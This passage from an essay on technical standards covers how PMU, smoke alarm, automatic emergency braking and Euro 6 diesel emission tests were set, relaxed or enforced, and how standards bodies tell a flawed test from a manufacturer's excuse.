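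The standard was therefore too strict about ROCOF on a steady signal and far too lax about it on a swinging one. The laboratory results drew attention only to the excessive strictness, because manufacturers complain about tests they fail and have no reason to complain about tests that are too easy. Running a null device through every test before publication is an easy way to find tests that are too lax, both in AI benchmarks and in standards for grid devices.

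### Results too close to call

Even a well-designed test has some measurement uncertainty, the range within which the true value probably lies. At the required accuracy of 0.25 percent, a TVE reading of 0.9 percent could come from a device whose true error is anywhere from 0.65 to 1.15 percent. With a 1 percent limit, the laboratory can therefore be confident of a pass only below 0.75 percent and of a failure only above 1.25 percent. Readings between those values are indeterminate, and that range is half as wide as the limit itself.

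In NIST's final report, for example, a prototype called PMU D passed every M class test. In P class, Goldstein records the time its phasor reading took to settle after a phase step as indeterminate at all six reporting rates, so nobody could say whether PMU D complied with P class. Someone has to decide whether to count an indeterminate result as a pass, which favours the manufacturer, or as a failure, which favours the user.

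Following the 2011 text could add to the uncertainty of a step test. It recommends about ten shifted repetitions, which give one point every 10 milliseconds at ten reports a second. It also allowed a P class phasor 28 milliseconds to settle. To check that limit with four times the accuracy, a laboratory has to measure to within 7 milliseconds, so it needs about fifteen repetitions or a way to estimate between the points.

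The laboratory's signal can also be a source of error. The 2011 text allows it to contain stray signals of just under 0.2 percent of the main signal. If a device sends 30 reports a second and a stray signal of that strength lies 15 hertz from the grid frequency, the unfiltered ROCOF error is

0.002 × 2π × 15² ≈ 2.8 hertz per second

A filter that weakens the stray signal by a factor of 100 still leaves an error of 0.028 hertz per second, nearly three times the smallest 2011 limit. A laboratory could therefore meet the purity rule and still fail a good device. The separate rule on test accuracy should prevent this, but only if the laboratory notices that the purity rule is not enough.

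### A common procedure for every laboratory

The amendment corrected individual tests but did not explain how to carry them out. IEEE's *Synchrophasor Measurement Test Suite Specification* was written to fill this gap. It explains that the standard specifies the input signals and the limits but not the test procedure or the calculations, so different test designers may get different results. In GlobalSpec's *IEEE Introduces Uniform Test Plan for Power Grid Synchrophasors* (2015), Anthony Johnson, an engineer on the project, says compliance had been "left to the interpretation of the given organization doing the testing".

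Whether a device passes could depend on how its result is calculated. The 2011 text states that a result is the average, the root mean square (a kind of average that gives large errors more weight) or the maximum over at least five seconds, and that each test specifies which. The modulation test specifies the maximum. The steady-state tables only have columns headed "Max", which a reader could take to mean the largest error allowed. At 60 reports a second, five seconds yield 300 readings. If the errors are random noise, the largest of these is typically about three times the root mean square. A device with root-mean-square ROCOF noise of 0.005 hertz per second would therefore meet the 0.01 limit if the result were the root mean square, but miss it if the result were the maximum.

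The outline in NASPI's *Test Suite Specification* (2013) settles this by reporting the maximum error for each run. It also requires laboratories to

- test the frequency range in steps of 0.1 hertz and each of the 50 harmonics separately
- record the device's tracking and filter settings
- trace the amplitude and phase of their signals to national standards
- document and verify the uncertainty of the "true" values with which they compare the device's reports.

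The specification was written to remove ambiguity. IEEE released it in January 2015, three years after publishing the 2011 standard and ten months after the amendment. According to NASPI (2015), the committee behind the specification included manufacturers, utilities and NIST, and the committee issued a second version that September because pilot tests had revealed problems with the first.

### The crash-test dummy

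An American court once had to distinguish a demanding requirement from a defective test. In the early 1970s, the US Department of Transportation adopted a rule requiring cars to protect their occupants in a 30 mph crash into a barrier without anyone having to fasten a belt. To test a car, a laboratory would crash it with dummies inside and compare their instrument readings with injury limits. Chrysler and other manufacturers challenged the rule.

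In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the Department could require technology that manufacturers had not yet developed. The court therefore rejected the manufacturers' argument that airbags were not ready, but it agreed with them that the test dummy was inadequately specified. The law required safety standards to be objective, which the court took to mean, among other things, that repeating a test under identical conditions must give identical results. The specification did not adequately define how flexible the dummy's neck should be or how to build its head, and it allowed variations in the procedure for testing the stiffness of its chest, so two laboratories could each use a dummy that met the specification and get different readings from identical crashes.

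The court sent the rule back and ordered the Department to delay the requirement until a reasonable time after it had issued a proper specification. The court did not ask for weaker protection, but cars without automatic protection remained legal during the delay.

### How to tell a flaw from an excuse

A manufacturer whose product has failed has an incentive to blame the test. The carmakers blamed the test in court, alongside other arguments that the judges rejected, and PMU manufacturers had seats on the committee that wrote the test specification. Such a complaint may still be valid, but someone without the manufacturers' interest in the outcome should be able to check it.

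Outsiders can verify many of the PMU flaws. They can compare the two definitions of latency, or work out what a null device would score, without owning a PMU or trusting a company's account of its hardware. They could also confirm that the dummy's specification lacked details. A claim that a limit is too expensive to meet is harder to verify because the manufacturer usually holds the evidence.

A revision is also easier to trust when it fixes flaws that made the test too easy. The PMU group tightened the modulation limits that a null device could pass, which helped no manufacturer. If the group had changed only the tests that devices were failing, its corrections would have been harder to distinguish from leniency.

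A corrected test should still reject poor devices. In NIST's final results, which use the amended tests, the reference model and PMU D passed the ramp test at every rate, while PMU B missed the frequency limit at all six reporting rates in both classes. The reference model's pass is weaker evidence than it appears, because IEEE corrected the model and the test in the same amendment, but PMU D shows that a physical device could pass.

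Some failures do not depend on the flaw. A laboratory can recalculate a result under each reasonable interpretation of the text, and if the device fails under all of them, the fault is in the device. The frequency reading that was 34 milliseconds late was wrong throughout the ramp, so it would have failed however many reports the laboratory ignored at the ends. The manufacturer supplied new firmware without waiting for the amendment.

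## The case for keeping the requirement and giving manufacturers time

A standards body can also keep the limit and the test and give manufacturers several years to build products that pass. A standard deliberately set beyond what current products can do, to make manufacturers develop better ones, is called a technology-forcing standard.

Manufacturers design products to pass the required tests, so when a new test covers a hazard that the old one left out, most existing products will probably fail it. Their failure is a reason to keep the new test. If a standards body relaxed every limit that no existing product could meet, its standards would only describe what was already on sale. Roscoe and colleagues concede that the amended PMU standard comes close to this.

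Giving manufacturers time leaves the public exposed to the hazard for a few more years. The case for doing so depends on whether better products eventually arrive, as they partly did with American smoke alarms.

### Sofa fires and hamburgers

UL, an American product-testing organisation, publishes UL 217, the US standard for home smoke alarms. Most alarms use one of two types of sensor. An ionization sensor passes a small current through air that a radioactive source has made conductive, and the alarm sounds when smoke weakens the current. A photoelectric sensor detects light that smoke particles scatter.

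Cleary (2016), in the NIST report *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms*, recounts how UL came to change the smoke alarm standard. In the early 2000s, NIST set fire to furniture and mattresses and found that both ionization and photoelectric alarms gave enough warning in many fires. Ionization alarms were typically much slower to detect smouldering fires, and photoelectric alarms were a little slower to detect flaming ones, so NIST and other organisations recommended that households install both. Cleary preferred a standard that sets the required performance and lets manufacturers choose the sensor.

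The old test fires also left out polyurethane foam, a major fuel in upholstered furniture. Researchers at UL and a fire-safety foundation found that the foam's smoke differed from the smoke in the UL 217 tests, so an alarm could pass every test without being exposed to the kind of smoke a burning sofa produces.

Making alarms more sensitive risks more false alarms from cooking, which lead people to disable them. UL therefore proposed three tests together, and its standards panel adopted them in the eighth edition of UL 217, issued in October 2015. The limits refer to obscuration, the percentage of light that smoke blocks over a distance of one foot:

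- When polyurethane foam is in flames, the alarm must sound by the time obscuration reaches 5 percent per foot.
- When the foam is smouldering, the alarm must sound by 12 percent per foot.
- When two frozen hamburgers are cooking under an electric element, the alarm must stay silent up to 1.5 percent per foot.

NIST had advised on the foam limits, using measurements from full-scale fires and an analysis of how much time people have to escape. The PMU group had no comparable basis for its ROCOF limits. The hamburger limit had a weaker basis than the foam limits. Cleary calls the choice of limit "somewhat subjective" and thinks UL chose it to challenge current alarms.

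### Forty-five models and no passes

The panel adopted the tests with limited information on how existing alarms would perform. Cleary then obtained 270 alarms, six units each of 45 models from seven manufacturers. Nearly all the models were bought in shops between November 2015 and January 2016. He first exposed every unit to smoke from a smouldering cotton wick, the sensitivity test in the standard's previous edition, and all but one model responded within the permitted range.

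For the new tests, he built a room to UL's dimensions and ran each test three times. The table gives the number of models that met each limit in all three runs.

| Sensors | Models | Smouldering foam | Flaming foam | Hamburgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoelectric, some with a carbon monoxide or heat sensor | 23 | 22 | 0 | 4 |
| Ionization, some with a carbon monoxide sensor | 18 | 3 | 18 | 1 |
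| Both photoelectric and ionization | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 45 | 29 | 21 | 5 |

None of the 45 models met all three limits. Eleven met two, and the rest met one or none. But each limit was met by at least one alarm on sale, which was a reason to think that a redesigned alarm might meet all three.

Three of the four models with both sensors passed both fire tests, so some alarms could already detect both kinds of fire in time. But all four sounded too early in every hamburger run, even under a looser limit of 1 percent per foot. Cleary concluded that manufacturers might find it difficult to pass simply by putting both sensors in one alarm.

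He also checked whether moderately easier limits would have changed the result. With limits of 7 percent for flaming foam, 16 percent for smouldering foam and 1 percent for hamburgers, he counted only three of the 45 models as passing, and one of those met the hamburger limit in only two of its three runs. This means that few good alarms had narrowly missed the original limits.

One photoelectric model, which had failed the cotton-wick test, never sounded in any of the room tests. Cleary gave it no credit for staying silent during the hamburger runs. An alarm that never sounds would pass the hamburger test, and one that sounds constantly would pass both fire tests, so the two requirements are useful only in combination.

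The smouldering results for ionization alarms are less certain than the rest. The smoke in NIST's room fell outside the range that UL 217 prescribes, so Cleary had to judge most of those models by the current in a reference ionization chamber instead of by obscuration.

### What manufacturers did with the time

Testing laboratories decide when alarms must meet a new edition to earn certification. In 2016, Cleary expected them to allow several years for redesign. *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements* (Mensch, Veley and Cleary, 2024) reports that every alarm has had to pass the three tests since June 2024, more than eight and a half years after UL issued the eighth edition. UL kept the tests in the ninth edition in 2020.

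By then, manufacturers had redesigned their alarms. Mensch and colleagues obtained four models certified to the ninth edition. Two carried markings for radioactive material, so they presumably contain ionization sensors. The other two had no such markings and presumably work by scattered light. If so, manufacturers have overcome a limitation of the 23 photoelectric models in the earlier study, none of which reliably met the flaming-foam limit. The new models had to meet that limit to be certified. A rule requiring both types of sensor in every alarm would have ruled out these designs.

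The new alarms have passed two realistic fire tests, and few older models could pass both. This is good evidence for giving manufacturers time. It doesn't show how much earlier the new alarms would wake someone in a real house, because the 2024 study tested them only with cooking.

### False alarms in a mock kitchen

In 2016, Cleary doubted that a single hamburger test could represent all cooking, because different foods produce different particles. He wrote that only tests on alarms built to the new standard could settle the question, and the 2024 study carried out those tests.

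Mensch and colleagues compared the four new models with six older ones, two with each type of sensor and two with both. They put 12 alarms on the ceiling of a mock kitchen, about 1.9 metres from the front of the cooker, and moved the alarms between runs so that no model always had the best position. They cooked ten items normally, including pizza, bacon, vegetables and toast. They cooked each item six times with the extractor hood off and six times with it on, for a total of 120 tests. The table shows how often the alarms sounded during cooking or in the two minutes afterwards.

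| Cooking | New | Older ionization | Older photoelectric | Older combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broiled hamburgers, hood off | 46% | 75% | 17% | 50% |
| Fried hamburger, hood off | 71% | 58% | 25% | 25% |
| Bacon, hood off | 83% | 92% | 75% | 67% |
| Dark toast, hood off | 50% | 100% | 0% | 58% |
| All ten items, hood off | 31% | 43% | 12% | 21% |
| All ten items, hood on | 8% | 9% | 8% | 12% |

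The new alarms were not clearly less likely than the older ones to sound during cooking. With the hood off, they sounded less often than the older ionization alarms but more often than the other two groups. If each model counts equally, the new alarms sounded in 31 percent of the hood-off tests and the older ones in 26 percent. Turning the hood on made far more difference than using a new alarm, lowering the figures to 8 and 10 percent.

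Even hamburgers set off the new models, although all of them had passed the official hamburger test. The mock kitchen was much smaller than the official test room, and the alarms were closer to the oven. The standard also allows an alarm to sound once the smoke exceeds 1.5 percent per foot, so a model can pass and still sound while someone is cooking hamburgers.

Frying a hamburger exposed a more serious weakness in the test. With the hood off, frying set off the new alarms more often than broiling did, and they sounded at an average obscuration of only 0.5 percent per foot, a third of what they had to tolerate in the official test. The test also represents toast badly. Cleary had found that toast set off ionization alarms while producing almost no measurable obscuration, so an obscuration limit is a poor guide to whether an alarm will ignore toast.

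With the hood off, the best of the new models sounded in 17 percent of tests and the worst in 52 percent, although both had passed the same test. Four models are too few to describe the whole market, but they show that certification does not guarantee a low rate of false alarms.

Mensch and colleagues at NIST conclude that the hamburger test is still useful as a baseline, so that alarms sensitive enough to pass the new fire tests are no worse than older ones at ignoring cooking. With the hood off, that is true only in comparison with older ionization alarms, but the older photoelectric models had an advantage because they did not have to pass the flaming-foam test. The combined models of 2016 suggest that without the hamburger test, manufacturers could have used both sensors, passed the fire tests and sold an alarm that people disconnect because it sounds whenever they cook.

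The foam tests exposed alarms to the hazard they were required to detect. The hamburger test used one food to represent all cooking, and manufacturers' success with it didn't carry over reliably to other foods. Giving manufacturers more time will not correct a test of this kind. If UL wants alarms to ignore fried food and toast, it will have to test them with those foods.

### A car that must not touch the target

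Regulators are now trying technology forcing with automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent crash and the driver has not reacted. Most new cars in the United States already have it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that all 20 manufacturers in a voluntary scheme have fulfilled their pledge to install it in nearly all vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. The remaining dispute is about how well the system must work.

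In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued FMVSS 127. The rule requires cars to avoid hitting a dummy vehicle or pedestrian in track tests at up to 100 km/h. A car that slows from 100 km/h to walking pace before hitting the target fails, although it would have prevented most of the harm. The rule also requires cars to detect pedestrians in the dark, and it includes two tests of whether a car brakes when there is no danger, which serve the same purpose as UL's hamburger test.

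NHTSA first proposed giving manufacturers three years. Insurance Journal's *US to Require New Cars to Have Emergency Braking Systems by 2029* (2024) reports that the final rule gave them five, until September 2029, with another year for some small manufacturers.

NHTSA (2024) acknowledges that the rule is technology-forcing. The agency argues that Congress authorized it to require improvements in existing technology, as the court held in the Chrysler case, and that a rule can be practicable even if no single car yet meets every part of it. The law still requires the rule to be practicable, so NHTSA needed evidence that carmakers could comply by 2029.

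None of the vehicles in NHTSA's 2020 research met all the requirements. According to NHTSA, one of the 2023 models it later tested did, and that car cost less than the market average. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, disagreed, saying that the car had avoided the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, but not on every run under the hardest condition. Both accounts can be true, because a car can be able to pass a test that it sometimes fails. But the rule allows no failed runs, so by the Alliance's account no car had yet met it.

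NHTSA also relied on how quickly cars were improving. When IIHS drove cars towards a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h, the share that avoided it on every run rose from 10 percent of 2023 models to 56 percent of 2024 models. But this test was easier than one at 100 km/h, because braking distance increases with the square of speed. A car needs about twice as much road to stop from 100 km/h as from 70, and its sensors have to recognise the obstacle from correspondingly further away.

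### What NHTSA granted and what it refused

The Alliance, Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Glickenhaus petitioned NHTSA to reconsider. In November 2024, the agency agreed to correct or clarify several tests but kept the performance requirement.

In one test, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. With a very narrow car at the extreme of the permitted tolerances, this test was harder than NHTSA had intended, so the agency changed the scenario. It also specified where to put the microphone that measures the warning sound and clarified where the visual warning must appear. The petitioners had asked for a definition of an "imminent" collision, and NHTSA removed the word from the performance test for braking behind another vehicle because that test does not evaluate when the brakes come on.

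The regulator refused to let cars touch the target at up to 10 km/h, to allow a switch just for turning the system off, or to accept five successful runs out of seven.

Allowing repeated runs, as the carmakers requested, would have made the rule much easier to meet. Suppose a car avoids the target 95 percent of the time, and a laboratory tests it under 20 different conditions. Its chance of passing all 20 is 36 percent if it gets one attempt at each, and 93 percent if it needs five successes in seven attempts at each. To have a 95 percent chance of passing with single attempts, the car would have to avoid the target about 99.7 percent of the time. The carmakers were right that a single-attempt rule requires a large margin, but they were asking NHTSA to accept cars that might hit the target in two runs out of seven.

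Consumer groups approved of the decision. Consumer Reports' *NHTSA Protects Consumer Safety, Leaves Strong Automatic Emergency Braking Rule Intact* urged every manufacturer to start work immediately on better systems.

### A proposal to wait until 2031

The Alliance challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025, days before a change of administration. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court paused the case the following month, at the new administration's request, while the Department of Transportation reviewed the rule. The 2029 deadline remained in place.

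On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The title of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the deadline is still 2029 until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The proposal is open to public comment for 60 days after its official publication.

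When NHTSA issued the rule in 2024, it called automatic braking "mature enough" to require and expected many cars to comply early. But in 2026, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that cars still had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

These results are weaker evidence for a delay than they seem. The 2025 models did not have to comply with a rule that took effect in 2029, and manufacturers had settled much of their design before NHTSA issued the rule. Similarly, the smoke alarms that Cleary bought in 2015 were a poor guide to what manufacturers could build by 2024. Prototypes intended for 2029 would be better evidence. NHTSA has asked for performance data along with the comments, and carmakers are best placed to supply it, although they also have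 the most to gain from a delay.

A better reason for the extension is the time it takes to develop a car. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a magazine for truck drivers, quotes a statement in the agency's notice that companies make engineering and marketing decisions years before a vehicle goes on sale. A company that cannot certify a model by the deadline cannot legally sell it. If NHTSA waited for enough evidence to be certain that a model would fail, it might be too late to redesign it.

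The proposal would also add a procedure for checking whether a car detects faults in its own braking system. Manufacturers asked for one in 2024, and NHTSA refused. The agency is therefore still correcting the test after the first round of petitions, and it may have dismissed that request too quickly. It is now inviting comments on whether the rule is practicable and whether unexpected braking is dangerous, so the no-contact requirement itself could change.

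Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) opposes both the delay and any weakening of the rule. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that manufacturers already had more than five years and that about 90 percent of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The 90 percent figure doesn't refute the carmakers' objection, since having a system is easier than avoiding all contact at 100 km/h. The group's stronger argument is that the department delaying the rule is also speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking too.

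### The price of holding out

Keeping a requirement and giving manufacturers time to meet it leaves inferior products on sale until the deadline. For more than eight years after UL issued its new tests, shops could sell alarms certified to the older edition. Some models in Cleary's study had ten-year batteries, so a similar alarm bought in early 2024 could remain in use until 2034.

*Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, gives NHTSA's estimate of the braking rule's benefit as at least 360 lives saved and 24,000 injuries avoided each year. If carmakers made no improvements without the rule, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths. The true figure should be lower, because many cars are improving anyway.

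The rule would cost an estimated $354 million a year, or roughly a million dollars for each life saved, without counting the injuries it would prevent. NHTSA expects the benefits over the vehicles' lifetimes to exceed the costs by at least $5.8 billion. The manufacturers told NHTSA that it had not fully considered the costs of compliance. The Alliance has called the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology and warned that companies might withdraw some models.

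A product can also get worse in other ways. A car that brakes earlier and harder to avoid every target may also brake for a shadow and be hit by the car behind. Land Line reports that NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints that they braked for no reason. Some stopped completely in a traffic lane. Two false-braking tests cannot cover every shadow and guardrail that might trigger the brakes, just as one hamburger test could not cover all cooking.

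Repeated extensions can also discourage investment, because a deadline encourages companies to invest only if they expect the regulator to enforce it. A manufacturer that spends heavily to comply by 2029 loses part of its advantage if its competitors get until 2031. Some extensions are unavoidable. The US fire-alarm code of 2013 required alarms near kitchens to resist cooking smoke by 2016, but no product standard yet defined how to test for this, so the deadline was moved to 2019. A regulator or standards body can reduce the risk to investment by publishing in advance what evidence would justify an extension.

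During the transition to the new smoke-alarm standard, buyers could still choose certified products because the previous edition remained valid. Utilities would have been worse off with a similar arrangement for PMUs, because the 2005 standard had no limits for changing signals. IEEE amended the 2011 standard to give utilities more achievable dynamic limits 27 months after approving the original ones. If it had instead kept the original limits and allowed as much time as smoke-alarm manufacturers received, those limits would not have taken effect until August 2020.

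Even with more time, some PMUs could not have complied. Manufacturers could correct a late frequency reading with new firmware, and a deadline might have made them do it sooner. But more time would not have shortened the window that a selective filter needs. For requirements that were difficult but achievable, IEEE could have enforced a looser limit at once and announced a stricter one for a later date. Utilities could then have bought compliant devices, and manufacturers would still have had a reason to improve them.

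## The case that revisions protect products instead of the public

A standards body that enforces a looser limit now and promises a stricter one later may never enforce the stricter one. Critics suspect this will happen whenever companies help to revise a standard that their own products failed. They concede that the arguments about noise, filters and ambiguous wording may all be true, but believe the standards body listens to them because they suit the companies.

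The PMU amendment partly supports this suspicion, since manufacturers could help write it and most of its changes made the standard easier for their products to meet. European diesel cars are a better case for judging it, because the relaxation was larger, the pollution harmed people's health, and three cities challenged the decision in court.

### Why the number is the easiest thing to change

Redesigning a product takes years and rewriting a test takes research, but changing a limit only requires a vote to edit one number, and the certificate keeps the same name afterwards.

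Manufacturers also hold most of the information a committee needs for that decision, including what better products would cost.

Manufacturers also have more reason than the public to attend the meetings where standards are revised. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little. A carmaker facing a redesign of its engines can pay engineers to attend meetings for years. Someone who lives beside a busy road would gain a little from a stricter limit, but would have to learn about exhaust chemistry to argue for it.

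Consensus rules let a minority block a standard. IEEE approves a standard only if at least 75 percent of the yes and no votes are yes. In a balloting committee of 90, about the size of the one that voted on the 2011 PMU standard, 23 opponents can stop a draft. The others may accept a looser text rather than have no standard.

Finally, a manufacturer can calculate what a lower limit would cost it, but nobody can identify the people harmed by a relaxed one. *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that nitrogen dioxide caused 78,000 premature deaths across 41 European countries in 2014. No doctor can tell which of those people would have lived longer if cars had met a lower limit.

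All of this can happen without dishonesty. Engineers who have struggled with a design for years can sincerely believe that a limit is unreasonable, and they may be right.

### What balance and openness can prevent

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies including IEEE, has rules meant to counter this influence. No single interest group, such as producers or users, may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on other committees. Anyone materially affected may take part. Committees must consider written objections and give objectors a way to appeal.

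These rules stop manufacturers from outvoting everyone else, but manufacturers can still block a draft, because a third of the votes is more than enough to defeat a text that needs 75 percent. The rules also cannot give users the manufacturers' test data.

Openness can even help the side with more money. In 1980, a maker of plastic electrical conduit asked the National Fire Protection Association to allow its product in the National Electrical Code, which many American states adopt as law. An expert panel approved the proposal. Steel companies then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board found that the companies had circumvented its rules without violating them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to exempt this conduct from antitrust law. The steel companies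 wanted to keep out a competitor, but the same tactic would also work to relax a limit.

### Diesel cars that were clean in the laboratory

In 2007, the European Union set a limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre for diesel cars as part of its Euro 6 emission standards. Laboratories tested each new type of car on rollers, following an artificial pattern of speeds.

On the road, diesel cars emitted far more. Giechaskiel and colleagues, who worked for the European Commission, the EU's executive body, give these ratios:

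| Stage | Limit | On the road, compared with the limit | Implied road emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | 500 mg/km | About 2 times | About 1,000 mg/km |
| Euro 5 | 180 mg/km | 3–4 times | 540–720 mg/km |
| First Euro 6 cars, 2012–2015 | 80 mg/km | 3–7 times | 240–560 mg/km |

The limit fell by 84 percent between Euro 3 and Euro 6, but by these figures typical road emissions fell by only 44 to 76 percent.

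Giechaskiel and colleagues blame both the unrepresentative laboratory test and defeat devices, which are illegal control strategies that reduce exhaust cleaning outside test conditions. Some software recognised the test cycle, and some reduced the cleaning at temperatures the test did not cover. The Volkswagen scandal of September 2015 made the practice famous. Carmakers, like the PMU manufacturers, had designed for the existing test, but some had also broken the law.

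### A road test with more than twice the limit

The Commission had started work on a road test in January 2011, well before the scandal. It set up a working group open to all interested parties, including carmakers. In the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test, the car carries a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes. The system measures the NOx concentration and exhaust flow every second to calculate the mass of NOx emitted. The test result is the total mass divided by the distance driven.

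The limit on the road is the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor:

road limit = conformity factor × 80 mg/km

In October 2015, weeks after the scandal broke, representatives of the member states voted to set the factors at 2.1 for a transitional period and 1.5 after that. DieselNet's *EU*, a reference page on the road test, reports that the second figure fell to 1.43 before it took effect, and then to 1.10.

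| New types from | Factor | Diesel road limit | Estimated extra error of portable instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km | Up to 30% (2015) |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km | 24–43% (2017) |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km | 23% (2021) |

The estimates in the last column come from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service.

The factor of 2.1 combined two allowances with different purposes. The recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016), which explain the reasons for the law, justify the final factor by the measurement error of portable instruments and the higher first factor as a way to let manufacturers "gradually adapt". Of the extra 88 milligrams that a car could emit during the transition, 40 therefore allowed for measurement error, and the other 48 gave carmakers time to adapt.

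The critics have a strong case against those 48 milligrams. Manufacturers had known about the 80-milligram limit since 2007, ten years before the road test became binding. They needed time to adapt their cars only because the cars had never met the limit outside the laboratory. *Cities win challenge to protect people's health* (2018), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, argues that the Commission undermined a test meant to address the scandal when it let cars emit more than double the limit.

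### How much was measurement error

The other 40 milligrams have a better justification. A laboratory collects exhaust in bags and measures the NOx once, right after calibrating its analyser. A portable analyser measures for about two hours while the car shakes and the temperature changes, and its zero point can drift. If it reads 5 parts per million too high from the start of the test, the error typically adds as much as 15 milligrams per kilometre to the result, and as much as 25 with the largest engines or in town.

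In October 2015, the month of the vote, the JRC told the working group that portable instruments might add up to 30 percent to the uncertainty, but the regulation allowed 50 percent. Giechaskiel and colleagues defend the higher figure as a conservative estimate, because the lower one was based on the assumption of gradual drift and covered only engines of up to 3 litres.

For its 2017 review, the JRC used voluntary submissions from seven technical institutes, two instrument makers and five carmakers, along with road tests from nine member states. The extra error was 24 percent if the drift built up steadily during the trip and 43 percent if it all occurred at the start. The Commission lowered the margin to 43 percent, the top of that range.

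The measurements suggest that the worst case is rare. The calculation assumed a drift of 5 parts per million, the maximum permitted, but in 384 drift tests the mean and median were both below 0.5, and only 2.1 percent of the tests exceeded 5. The JRC also counted only drift that raises the reading, to ensure that no car failed because of instrument error, although drift in the other direction can let a dirty car pass. The margin therefore favored manufacturers in nearly every uncertain case.

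Even this generous estimate of error cannot explain the transitional limit. At its largest, the JRC's estimate was 12 percent of the car's emissions plus 25 milligrams per kilometre. A car that truly emitted 127 milligrams would read at most

127 × 1.12 + 25 ≈ 167 mg/km

It would pass the limit of 168 with the instruments at their worst, although it emitted nearly 60 percent more than Euro 6 allowed.

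There is less evidence that carmakers distorted the estimate of error itself. They supplied some of the data, but the margin still fell. Instrument makers had a commercial interest in showing that their equipment was accurate, and in 2016 they supported halving the permitted drift. A working group whose members have opposing commercial interests may restrain manufacturers more than one that only reserves seats for the public.

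### The cities go to court

Paris, Brussels and Madrid asked the EU's General Court to annul the new limits, and they largely won on 13 December 2018 (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018). The Commission could decide how to test cars, but only the EU's legislators could change the limits, which were an essential element of the 2007 law. That law required cars to meet the limits in real driving, so the Commission could not multiply them by a factor.

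The judges also held that, even if instrument error could justify some adjustment, this one was so large that it was "impossible to know" whether a car met Euro 6. They annulled only the provision that set the NOx limits, left the rest of the road test in force, and kept the annulled limits in effect for a further period so that legislators could replace them.

The Commission proposed a law in June 2019 to reinstate the factors. The European Parliament wanted them to end by 30 September 2022, after which only the raw road results would count. According to a paper from the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, Parliament was willing to move the date but linked the phase-out to air quality. The Council objected to ending the factors without scientific evidence that the instruments had improved enough. By April 2021, Parliament and the Council had not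 agreed.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission had meanwhile appealed, and on 13 January 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned the judgment. *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) explains that the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to bring the case. Under the law in question, member states cannot keep approved cars off the market, but a city may still restrict traffic to reduce pollution.

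The Court of Justice neither confirmed nor rejected the General Court's reasoning on whether the Commission had been entitled to relax the limits. Its ruling illustrates the critics' complaint about diffuse interests. The cities sued to protect their residents' air and lost because the rule did not affect their legal position directly enough.

They may still have influenced the outcome. In *Euro 6e*, a policy paper for the International Council on Clean Transportation, Dornoff (2022) attributes the next reduction to the 2018 judgment. Member states approved the factor of 1.10 in July 2022, six months after the Court of Justice overturned that judgment.

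### What the road test changed

The best defence of the lenient road test is that the strict laboratory test had worked so badly. The first Euro 6 cars typically emitted 240 to 560 milligrams per kilometre on the road. Manufacturers had to cut that by 30 to 70 percent to meet a road limit of 168. Enforcing a limit of 80 immediately would have removed at most another 88 milligrams per kilometre from each car. Keeping only the laboratory test would have left typical emissions 72 to 392 milligrams per kilometre above the road limit.

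This comparison assumes that the alternative to a lenient road test was no road test. Member states had to approve the limits, and they might have rejected or delayed a test that nearly every diesel model failed. But they voted just after the scandal, when carmakers were in a weak position to resist, so they might also have approved a stricter test.

The evidence on newer cars supports the test. DieselNet credits it with forcing manufacturers to fit more robust NOx controls and reports that far more diesels now comply under most operating conditions. In a statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*, the Commission says the test brought "a major decrease" in the emissions of all new types. The Commission was judging its own policy, but Dornoff also calls the test a success, and he had no stake in defending the factor, which he says substantially relaxed the limits.

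The road test's share of the improvement is less certain. Regulators were also tightening their supervision of engine software, and the scandal had made cheating much riskier. Approval limits also apply only to emissions on a valid test trip. Dornoff notes that under the rules in force before September 2023, cars could emit 60 percent more at temperatures between 30 and 35 degrees Celsius. With the factor of 1.43, this allowed 183 milligrams per kilometre, more than twice the Euro 6 limit, on an ordinary summer day in Madrid. The EU removed this tolerance for new types approved from January 2025.

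### What Euro 7 keeps

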